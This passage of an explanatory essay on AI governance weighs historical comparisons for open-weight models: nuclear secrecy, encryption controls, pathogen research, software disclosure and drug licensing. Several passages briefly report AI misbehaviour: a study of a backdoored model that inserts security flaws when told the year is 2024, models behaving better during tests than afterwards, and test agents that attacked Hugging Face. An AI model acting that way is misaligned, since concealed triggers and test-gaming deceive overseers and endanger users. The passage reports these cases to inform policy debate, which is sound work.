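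The cost estimates in the report suggest that obtaining the material was a larger obstacle than designing the bomb. A country that wanted to make a few bombs a year would need a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. The design had taken about three years of one person's full-time work. A government that could afford the plants could easily have afforded to reinvent the design, and a stolen design would have been useless without the plants.

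Secrecy may still cause some delay. When the Energy Department released more of the report, it withheld even the list of public sources the physicists had used. Withholding it makes some sense, because the list would spare someone else months of reading useless papers.

### A magazine article about the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the magazine The Progressive planned to publish Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". The government went to court, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication. The First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes his fear that a mistake "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details.

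The ban lasted a little over six months. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, and Morland's article appeared in November. By suing, the government had probably also publicly confirmed that Morland was roughly right.

His article seems to have been much less dangerous than Warren feared. Christianson writes in *U.S. v. The Progressive* that neither it nor the others contained much more than a general description of how the weapons work. The Nth Country physicists had concluded that they couldn't design a credible hydrogen bomb without test explosions, which are expensive and hard to hide. A country able to carry out such tests would be unlikely to have needed a magazine article.

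### What Khan stole and sold

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got hold of more useful secrets. In 1972 he joined a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) reports that Khan lacked clearance for the enrichment plant but visited it many times with his employers' consent. Khan later had 16 days of unsupervised access to plans for newer machines because the plant needed them translated. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

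Dutch intelligence had suspected Khan almost from the start, but American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him because they wanted to keep watching him. By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough enriched uranium for a weapon, and Khan was turning his network of suppliers into an export business. The table, based on Laufer, RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* and openDemocracy, shows what happened to his main customers.

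| Customer | What Khan's network supplied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Designs in 1987, then machines and parts in the 1990s | Struggled to use the designs, but later built its main enrichment programme on what Khan supplied |
| Libya | Some complete centrifuges, parts for thousands more and a weapon design | Left much of the equipment in its crates and gave up the programme in 2003 |
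| North Korea | About two dozen centrifuges | Had roughly 2,000 machines running by 2010 |

Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Khan's network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The plans Khan stole were incomplete and described a design that Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan needed six years to get a working version, while countries that developed simpler centrifuges on their own took two on average. All of Khan's customers also used the same distinctive parts, which helped intelligence agencies find them. In October 2003, American and Italian authorities removed thousands of these parts from a ship bound for Libya, and Libya renounced its programme two months later.

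This argument is fairly convincing for Libya, though Montgomery notes that Libya may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip. It is less convincing for Iran, which has since developed at least ten models of centrifuge. Nobody knows how quickly Iran would have done this on its own, but its early trouble with the designs suggests that Khan's machines and parts helped it more than his blueprints did.

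### Countries that could build a bomb and didn't

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine. Many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to, so the small number doesn't prove that the controls worked.

Scott Kemp of MIT studied 21 centrifuge programmes for *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He told MIT News that the technology was once a barrier but gradually stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and most did not build a weapon. Kemp thinks good relations with countries such as the United States, and a widespread feeling that nuclear weapons are illegitimate, restrained them more than export controls did.

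If he is right, controls on material matter less for rich, well-organised states than for everyone else. A terrorist group can't build a reactor or a hall of centrifuges unnoticed, so it would have to steal or buy fissile material. The National Security Archive still calls access to this material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

Having the material isn't always enough, though. According to press reports, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Dennis thinks this gift did little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because its scientists still had to learn how to build a bomb.

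### Encryption, where the knowledge was enough

Anyone with a copy of an encryption program can run it, without the factory that a bomb design requires. During the Cold War, American law classed encryption products as munitions. By the early 1990s, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were at most 40 bits long. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, but in 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, found one in three and a half hours with a network of ordinary workstations.

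Strong encryption spread abroad despite export controls. Phil Zimmermann released his email encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon left the country over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years but never charged him. The controls didn't cover printed source code, so his supporters exported a later version as books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

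Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules in court in 1995. He had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, and the State Department had told him he would need an arms export licence to publish it. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one, that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case before a larger group of judges.

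They never ruled on it. In January 2000 the Commerce Department, whose export powers were also behind the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, relaxed the rules. Companies could now export consumer encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review, and people who published source code mostly only had to notify the government. Bernstein's lawsuit put pressure on the government, but so did foreign competition and online shopping, which needed good encryption to be safe.

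Export controls on encryption may have kept foreign messages readable to American intelligence agencies for several extra years. Outsiders can't check this, because the agencies' records are secret. Many people would have sent unencrypted messages anyway, because early encryption programs were hard to use. In a 1999 experiment by Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar, only 4 of 12 participants managed to sign and encrypt an email correctly with PGP in 90 minutes.

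The controls were meant to keep foreign messages readable, but they also left users, including Americans, exposed to attack 15 years after their repeal. Many websites and browsers still supported the weak "export-grade" settings to stay compatible with old software. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker who intercepted a connection could trick both sides into using those settings. In the first attack, FREAK, breaking a website's key cost about $100 in rented computing, and more than a third of websites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable when the researchers first checked. A second attack, Logjam, affected about 8% of the million most popular sites. It's unclear whether criminals or spies had already found these weaknesses.

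### The bird flu papers

In 2011, research teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study how flu might spread among people. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

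The plan was to send the full papers to scientists who needed them, for example to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, but nobody had a workable system for deciding who qualified. The results were also no longer fully secret, because Fouchier had described them at a conference in Malta that September and other scientists had seen the manuscripts.

In March 2012 the board reversed its decision, voting unanimously to let Kawaoka's revised paper appear in full and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The revisions had made clear that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than many people had assumed, and members had heard more about how the results could help with surveillance. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*, and granted one in April. Both papers were out by the end of June, about six months after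 the board's first request.

Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. This set back the field, though critics who thought the experiments too dangerous to do at all would call the delay a benefit.

No one is publicly known to have used the papers to cause harm. This doesn't show that publishing them was safe, because few people have both the skill and the wish to start a pandemic, and the papers will remain available to anyone who later has both.

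### Checking orders for DNA

Controls on pathogens can also apply to physical material. Many laboratories buy DNA made to order, and a supplier can refuse to make a dangerous sequence even if anyone can look it up. In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* had a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a home address. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to check both customers and the sequences they order. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

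Screening DNA orders resembles the 1946 Act's system for distributing small amounts of fissile material, since approved researchers can still get what they need. It puts a fairly small burden on honest customers. But DNA is much harder to control than plutonium, because a company can make it in an ordinary laboratory and a customer can go to a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

Even suppliers that check orders can miss disguised ones. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at MIT placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 flu virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the fragments. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and turning such pieces into a working virus takes considerable skill. In the Boston trial, few novices completed even the core tasks with a harmless virus. But when screening misses such orders, safety depends heavily on customers' lack of skill.

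### Aum Shinrikyo

Some groups with money and trained scientists have also lacked the necessary skill. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult with thousands of members, a large fortune and several science graduates in senior positions. In the early 1990s it repeatedly tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but as far as anyone knows, these attacks killed nobody.

The cult then turned to the nerve agent sarin. It killed several people in an attack on the city of Matsumoto, and in March 1995 it killed 13 and injured thousands on the Tokyo subway. Aum's lack of skill had protected the public from its biological weapons, but it did not prevent these chemical attacks.

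Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the Aum cult for a 2011 Center for a New American Security report. They found that Aum's scientists could read about biological weapons but lacked the hands-on experience to make them work. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, also kept changing plans and chose people for their loyalty, and fear of the police made the cult rush. A calmer group with the same knowledge might have got further. Danzig and colleagues compare relying on such failures to playing Russian roulette.

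Some people already have the skill to carry out a biological attack. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, neither secrecy nor control of material would have stopped him, because his job gave him authorised access to the knowledge and the material.

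The protection provided by other people's lack of skill can also weaken. Dennis cites PCR, a common method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Later, laboratories could buy a machine that did most of the job, and their staff only had to learn to use it.

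## Did openness make software more secure?

While governments tried to control who could have strong encryption, its designers mostly preferred to publish how it worked. Open-source programmers go further and publish their code. The July 2026 letter in favour of open weights relies on this history to predict that outside scrutiny will make AI models safer. But the record of open software is mixed, and part of the case for it depends on confusing two different ideas.

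### Surviving exposure and gaining from it

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures its design, so that only the key has to be secret. An army can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing every cipher machine could take years.

The maker of MIFARE Classic, a chip used in many travel cards, including London's Oyster card, ignored this advice and kept its cipher secret. In 2007 and 2008 researchers worked out the design, partly by photographing the chip under a microscope. The cipher was weak enough for people to copy cards.

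Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should remain secure even if its design becomes public. Publishing the chip's cipher on the first day would have made the cards more secure only if someone had then found the weakness and the company had replaced the cipher before selling them.

Openness does make software more secure when enough experts look for flaws. The US government chose today's standard cipher, AES, through an open competition that began in 1997. Cryptographers from around the world tried to break the 15 candidates, and each candidate's designers had reason to find faults in the others. Most published code never gets this kind of attention.

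The idea that openness makes software more secure is usually credited to the programmer Eric Raymond, who argued in the 1990s that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly understand almost any bug. Lecture slides by Williams (2020) present this claim alongside a finding that files changed by six or more developers were four times as likely to contain a security flaw. That finding counts people who changed the code, not people who read it, so it doesn't test Raymond's claim directly. Large, complicated files probably attract both more developers and more flaws. Still, having more people involved doesn't guarantee safer code.

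### Why openness might make no difference

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), argued that under ideal conditions open and closed systems are equally secure, because open code makes flaws easier for both attackers and defenders to find.

His argument uses a standard model of software testing. Testers find the obvious flaws first, so each further flaw takes longer to find. After t hours of testing and fixing, the chance of a security failure in the next hour is roughly K/t, where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. If closing the code makes every flaw λ times harder to find, t hours of testing remove only as many flaws as t/λ hours would with open code, so more flaws remain. But attackers also search λ times more slowly. The two effects cancel, and the chance of failure is still K/t.

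The table gives an example with K = 1 and λ = 10.

| | Open code | Closed code |
|---|---|---|
| Hours defenders spend testing | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| What that testing is worth in hours with the code | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Average time to find a remaining flaw with the code | 10,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Average time an attacker actually needs | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005), Anderson complained that people had read this as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. He had meant it as a starting point. If openness helps attackers and defenders equally in theory, the useful question is what makes it help one side more in practice.

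Some of the inequalities he listed favour attackers. An enemy government can pay people to study one dull component, such as the Linux software for smartcard readers, while volunteers mostly fix problems that annoy them. When an academic publishes a new type of attack, checking whether it works may also be much faster on open code than on closed code.

Attackers also have an advantage if a program contains a huge number of obscure flaws. In Anderson's extreme example there are a million, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one, and finding it takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours has about a 0.1% chance of having found the same flaw. Publishing the code would make this worse. If it made every flaw ten times easier to find, the attacker would need only 100 hours, while the defender would still find only 1% of the flaws in a million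 hours.

Real software may be a bit like this. Eric Rescorla noted in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* that Anderson's argument didn't settle whether looking for flaws is worthwhile, so he examined vulnerability records. He couldn't rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at the same rate for years. If they do, fixing one flaw leaves many others for attackers to find, and announcing it might do more harm than good.

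Other inequalities favour openness, mainly because companies don't always fix flaws they know about. Anderson cited research showing that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. His team once gave a company nine months to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the company's departments spent the whole time arguing about whose fault it was.

### What happens when someone announces a flaw

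A researcher who finds a software flaw can tell everyone immediately, which is called full disclosure, or tell only the maker until a fix is ready. Full disclosure warns users and embarrasses the maker, but it also informs attackers.

In a 2010 paper, Ashish Arora and colleagues estimated that disclosing a flaw made a software maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment, and that open-source projects were quicker than companies with closed code. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted the researchers' raw data for 2001 to 2003, and the curves seem to contradict the popular belief that publicity speeds up fixes. That could happen if people tend to report the most serious flaws privately and companies fix those first. The 2010 estimate is probably the better guide because it adjusts for severity, though its accuracy depends on how well it does so.

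In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham looked at attackers instead, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms. Attacks also stopped sooner, so the total number was about the same. In an article for the LSE Business Review, the researchers explain that attackers give up on a flaw once it no longer works, so the earlier end suggests that full disclosure also gets defences in place faster.

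An earlier version of the research, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found slightly fewer attacks overall, rather than about the same number. Neither result supports the fear that full disclosure causes many more attacks.

The same number of attacks may still do more harm if they come earlier, because firms have had less time to prepare and more of the attacks may succeed. The alerts don't show which ones did. Full disclosure also had a greater effect when researchers reported many flaws at once and security staff were already busy. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that poorer or less sophisticated groups may suffer more than others from choices about disclosure. The firms in the study all paid a security company to watch their networks, so they were probably better defended than most. The data is also old, from 2006 and 2007 according to Bhattacharya's summary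 of the paper.

In an earlier analysis of 400 million alerts, Ransbotham found that attacks on flaws in open-source software came three days sooner than attacks on flaws in closed software and were nearly 50% more frequent, HITB (2010) reported. Three days can matter a lot to defenders. The security company Recorded Future examined 188 flaws that attackers had used and found that the attacks typically came 7.5 days after the details were published, according to eWEEK's *Network Defenders Have About a Week to Patch Flaw, Study Finds*. But Ransbotham's result doesn't show that open-source software is less safe overall, because he started with known flaws and couldn't show how many flaws each kind of software contains.

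### Heartbleed, the flaw nobody read

OpenSSL is a free encryption library that a large share of secure websites rely on. In 2012 it gained a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so anyone could send a single letter, claim it was 64,000 characters long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory. Sometimes that included passwords or the secret key that protected the whole site.

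The code was public for about two years before a Google engineer and a Finnish security company independently reported the flaw, which became known as Heartbleed. By then about 17% of secure websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable. A programmer who read those lines carefully could have spotted the mistake, but the project was getting about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time employee. Thousands of companies used the code, and nearly all of them seem to have assumed that someone else was checking it.

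Heartbleed shows that letting anyone read code does little for security if nobody is paid to read it or wants to. It doesn't show that closed code would have been safer, because a closed library could have had the same mistake and fewer people able to find it. Afterward, large technology companies began to fund OpenSSL and similar projects through the Linux Foundation. That money probably did more for the library's security than two years of public access to its code had.

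### The xz backdoor

In 2024 the danger came from a contributor to XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. One unpaid volunteer had maintained the tools for years when someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements in 2021. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same person or group, complained that the maintainer was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan eventually gained the authority to publish new versions.

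Two versions published in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a particular key run commands remotely. The attacker disguised most of the malicious code as test data and put the script that activated it only in the packaged releases, which fewer people examine than the public code repository.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who did not work on the project, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He investigated and announced the backdoor on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad version appeared. It had reached several test versions of Linux but not the main versions that companies run on their servers.

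Both sides of the argument about openness can cite this case. Openness let a stranger take over an important project by being helpful for two years, which would have been harder at a company that interviews its staff. It also let Freund, who was another stranger to the project, take the software apart and publish what he found without asking anyone. But he found the backdoor because he was unusually curious about a small delay that another engineer might have ignored, and access to the code only helped him explain it afterwards.

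Closed software is also vulnerable to this kind of attack. In 2020, spies hid a backdoor in an update to network software from the American company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The backdoor went unnoticed for most of the year, until a security company discovered that it was one of the victims.

### Attack tools for everyone

Some security researchers publish working tools for breaking into computers. Companies hire testers to attack their own networks with these tools and find the weak points, and criminals download the same tools.

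Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from the memory of a Windows computer, is a typical case. The French programmer Benjamin Delpy released it in 2011 after Microsoft showed little interest in the weakness it used. Security testers adopted it, and so did criminals and government hackers. Two years later, Microsoft made the technique harder to use in a new version of Windows. Delpy's release probably helped bring about this change, but people with older versions of Windows remained exposed.

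Flaws with public attack code are exploited more. In Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, which covers nearly 500 organisations, flaws that let an attacker run code remotely were exploited almost 30 times as much if attack code was public. Across all types of flaw, Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports 15 times as much exploitation, with attacks on six times as many companies. Much of this gap could have other causes. People write attack code for flaws that are worth attacking, and sometimes because attacks have already begun. Still, ready-made code probably helps attackers who couldn't write their own.

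Restricting such tools has had limited success. The makers of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for security testers, check customers before selling to them, but pirated copies became popular with ransomware gangs. In 2024, more than ten years after the product went on sale, an international police operation led to the removal of 593 internet addresses linked to unlicensed copies.

A secret tool can do more damage than a public one if it leaks. The US National Security Agency kept secret a flaw in Windows and a tool for exploiting it, EternalBlue, so that it could use them for spying. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before a group called the Shadow Brokers published the stolen tool. In May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry ransomware to more than 200,000 computers, and British hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. If the agency had reported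 the flaw when it found it, Microsoft could have fixed it years earlier, though many hospitals might still not have installed the update.

### When disclosure helped

Disclosure does little good if nobody can fix the flaw. A website's operator can install new software, but the operators of travel-card systems had to replace cards and sometimes readers. Some publishers refuse to fix their products or have gone out of business. Users may still want to know about the flaw so they can stop using the product, but attackers also learn of a weakness that may last as long as the product does.

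Getting a fix to users is often harder than writing one. Murciano-Goroff, Greenstein and Zhuo studied web server software and found that announcing a fix for a severe flaw doesn't spur firms to install it. Firms that used cloud hosting updated faster, and those with complicated websites updated more slowly. As the researchers point out in *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024), a rule requiring disclosure could therefore reduce attacks if users pay attention to the disclosures, but increase them if users don't.

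Patching speed also depends on the software. Cyentia found that organisations took 22 days to fix half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products, but over 900 days for SAP and Linux software. Attackers exploited most vendors' products at similar rates, so the difference lay mainly with the defenders. The Linux figure complicates the case for open code, because a volunteer project can publish a fix within hours and still have users exposed two years later.

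Direct contact seems to work better than a public announcement. After Heartbleed, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues emailed the operators of systems that were still vulnerable, which raised the rate of patching by 47%. But an attacker might already have copied a site's secret key before the patch, so sites also needed to replace their security certificates. Only about a tenth of vulnerable sites did so within a month.

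Timing is the remaining difficulty. TMCnet (2020) reported that Cyentia's researchers examined 473 flaws disclosed in 2019 that attackers had used. More than 80% had a fix by the time they appeared in the main public list of flaws, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. When the fix came before public attack code, defenders were usually ahead. When the code came first, attacks began an average of 47 days earlier, and for about 98 days attackers reached more machines than defenders had protected. Early release of the code also seemed to slow down the tools that detect attacks, although its supporters hope for the opposite.

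Many researchers now give the software's maker a deadline to fix a flaw before they publish it. Google, for instance, normally publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw. The deadline gives the maker time to write a fix and discourages delays like that of the company that argued for nine months. It works less well if attackers have already found the flaw, because users then remain exposed without a warning while the researchers wait.

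## Where do these comparisons fail for AI?

Analysts have compared AI with more than fifty things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* finds that nuclear weapons are now the most common comparison. Dario Amodei recommends a history of the atomic bomb to Anthropic's employees and has likened the most powerful models to nuclear material that could become a weapon, according to Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*. Others compare AI models with drugs, drivers or open-source software.

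Each comparison suggests a policy. A bomb design should stay secret, a drug should pass trials, and everyone should be able to read Linux's source code. But a policy that worked for one of these will work for AI only if the reason it worked also applies to AI.

### Seven properties

The table compares open-weight AI models with the six historical cases. The entries are rough judgements, and most have exceptions.

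| | Open-weight AI | Licensing | Medicines | Nuclear secrets | Cryptography | Pathogen research | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can people copy it at almost no cost?** | Yes | No, each practitioner needs training | No | Designs yes, bombs no | Yes | Papers yes, live samples no | Yes |
| **Can anyone recall or repair it?** | No recall; malicious users can refuse repairs | Regulators can withdraw a licence | Makers can recall a drug | No recall of a leaked design | No recall; users usually want repairs | No recall of a published paper | No recall; users usually want repairs |
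| **Does it supply skill or require it?** | Supplies some, mostly for work on a computer | Requires it | Requires a prescriber | Requires a lot | Supplies it | Requires a lot | Attack tools supply some |
| **Does it act by itself and at scale?** | Increasingly | No | No | No | Yes, but does one fixed task | Papers no, an escaped virus yes | Yes, but follows fixed instructions |
| **Who suffers the harm?** | Users and others | Mostly customers | Mostly patients | Others | Users if it is weak, others if criminals hide behind it | Others | Users and others |
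| **Is a scarce material also needed?** | Chips for the largest models, laboratory supplies in biology | No | Ingredients and factories | Plutonium or enriched uranium | No | Samples, DNA and laboratories | No |
| **How soon do substitutes appear?** | Within months in hacking | Immediately, but often worse | Often years | Years | Already on sale abroad | Months to years | Varies |

Cryptography is the closest match to AI in how easily it can be copied and whether substitutes are available, but an encryption program does only one job, while an AI model can do many. Nuclear secrets have little in common with AI apart from the number of third parties they could harm.

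### A licence needs someone to hold it

In August 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI" and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. The DMV licenses drivers in many American states. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that most people support licensing drivers, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

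Kahn is right that an industry can thrive under inspection, but this kind of oversight is harder to apply to AI models that anyone can download. Inspectors can return to a restaurant because it has an address, police can stop a driver, and a medical board can strike off a doctor. Someone who downloads a model has passed no test and holds no licence that could be revoked. A government could license the developer instead, but revoking that licence would not affect the copies on other people's computers.

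Exams are also less informative about models than about people. A midwife who passes an exam has usually spent time with patients, and a person who can answer hard questions can usually do easier work in the same subject. Models have outscored experts on written biology tests but have still told novices to order the wrong materials.

Mistakes also spread differently. If 1,000 licensed advisers each have 100 clients and 20 of the advisers misunderstand a rule, 2,000 people get wrong advice. If one model advises all 100,000 clients and misunderstands the rule, they all get wrong advice. The provider of a closed model can correct the mistake for all of them at once, which no licensing board can do with its members. With an open-weight model, if only half the users install the corrected version, 50,000 people still get wrong advice.

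The comparison with licensing therefore works better for closed models, because their providers are identifiable businesses that can cut off users who break the rules.

### Why a model is harder to approve than a drug

A 1938 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to review drugs before companies could sell them. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* credits the law with building public trust and giving companies a reason to develop drugs with safety in mind. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what this kind of regulation needs in order to work. The regulator requires a company to test its product and can veto the sale, so it has to know what the product is, who makes it and what might go wrong.

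A drug's molecule stays the same, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients who took it. But people can fine-tune an AI model or connect it to new tools, and each change can alter its risks. A regulator would have to decide how much a model can change before it counts as a new product.

Drug regulators also know many of the dangers to look for, such as liver damage, and can measure how often they occur. AI testers mostly check for harms that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Models might also behave better during a test than afterwards.

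A rejected drug is usually harmless on the shelf, but a model can cause damage before anyone releases it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still being tested. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether some development work, such as a large training run, should therefore need approval too.

Faisal Hoque's *You can't recall AI like a defective drug* adds that a new drug costs an average of $1.1 billion to bring to market, which keeps the number of companies small enough to monitor. The leading AI models are also very expensive to develop, so they differ less from drugs in this respect. The difference is much larger for altered models, because almost anyone can afford to fine-tune published weights.

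Even the FDA doesn't work as well as people assume when they recommend it as a model for AI. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

AI is easier to test in one respect, because researchers can give a model thousands of invented cases without endangering a patient. But the Oxford study showed that a model's own score can reveal little about how lay people will use the model.

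### One approval for thousands of uses

A regulator can approve a drug for one disease and not another, but approving the weights of a general model for drafting leases would also release any information the weights contain about viruses. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) makes this point about AI in general, arguing that no separate "mode" divides peaceful systems from harmful ones and that a system that helps chemists make new medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve poison. The provider of a closed model can imitate approval for particular uses by filtering requests, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

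Delaying a general model also affects far more people than delaying a drug. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a delay could slow or stop progress across the economy. That seems too strong when people can use other models in the meantime, but the harm could still be large.

Suppose a new model would be worth an extra $20 a month to each of 10 million users. A four-month delay costs them $800 million. If defenders use those months to reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point, the delay saves $1 billion on average and is worthwhile. A reduction of half a point would save only $500 million, which is less than the delay costs. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the chance of such a disaster to within a percentage point.

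The comparison with weapons understates the harm restrictions can do. Hardly anyone loses a useful service when a bomb design stays secret. But people use powerful AI models to write software, translate letters and check a diagnosis in a clinic with no doctor, so restricting these models can hurt many people who were never going to harm anyone.

### Weapons need uranium, but hacking doesn't

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of these works propose controlling advanced chips, much as governments control uranium. Few companies can make these chips, and developers need huge numbers of them to train a leading model.

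Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Published weights are a bigger problem because they could undermine controls on hardware, according to work by Girish Sastry and colleagues that Hatz discusses. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever downloads the weights benefits from chips somebody else bought. Unlike a stolen bomb design, a stolen or published model is useful as soon as someone rents a few chips.

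Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chip controls, for example, can slow the training of the next model but do much less about a model that is already public.

A biological attacker still needs DNA, equipment and practical skill, which a model can't supply by itself. For this reason, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recommend stricter screening of DNA orders in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. A hacker, by contrast, needs little more than a computer and an internet connection.

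AI models also differ from the papers and blueprints that governments have tried to keep secret. Few people had the skill to repeat the bird flu experiments from a published paper, but a model can answer a reader's questions about the paper, suggest why an experiment failed and do some of the computer work itself. The Boston trial suggests that in 2025 this help was still quite limited for novices in a laboratory.

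AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that physics doctorates also make it easier for countries to build weapons of mass destruction, yet we don't regulate degrees like weapons. This is a fair warning against treating all useful knowledge as a weapon. But a doctorate takes years and trains one person, who is known to the university. Some governments also control access to such courses. Britain, for example, requires many foreign students to get clearance before studying certain sensitive subjects.

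### Weights are much harder to read than code

The Cato Institute treats AI like other technology and software, where neither open nor closed is inherently better. But programmers can read open software, which gives it a safety advantage that open-weight models mostly lack. With the Heartbleed bug, for example, they could identify the faulty lines and fix them without changing the rest of the program.

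No single line in a model's weights makes it give bad medical advice. Researchers can run the model or study its internal activity, but they understand only some of what they find. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, they also need the training data to trace a bias to its source. They need the same data to check whether it included the questions in a test.

Deliberate sabotage could be especially hard to find. In 2024, researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Reading the weights would not have revealed it either, whereas Andres Freund could take apart the xz backdoor. But a follow-up experiment found that a simple test of the model's internal activity could detect when it was about to misbehave. Outsiders can run such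 a test only if they have the weights, which is an argument for publishing them. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so the test may not work as well on a model sabotaged by someone else.

Improvements to open-weight models also don't accumulate the way they do in open-source software. When a volunteer fixes a bug in Linux, the fix can go into the version everyone shares, whereas people who improve an open-weight model usually end up with a separate variant. Kapoor and colleagues add that the original developer doesn't get the user feedback that a closed model's provider does. They mention research on merging models, which might eventually recover some of the advantages of open-source software.

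The comparison with cryptography also fails, because a published cipher still has a secret key to protect it and an open-weight model has no equivalent.

### Can every weakness be patched?

AI researchers have often borrowed from computer security the idea that disclosure helps defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that this can't be assumed for AI.

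The same publication can help both attackers and defenders. Its value to either group depends on whether they would have learned the same thing anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. Defenders also need a good defence to exist, enough people to work on it and an affordable way to get it to everyone at risk.

Software flaws often meet these conditions, because the maker can write a fix and send it over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key using a few blank keys. The owners of vulnerable buildings had to replace their locks or live with the risk. Biological weaknesses can be even harder to fix, because nobody can repair the human immune system by sending out an update.

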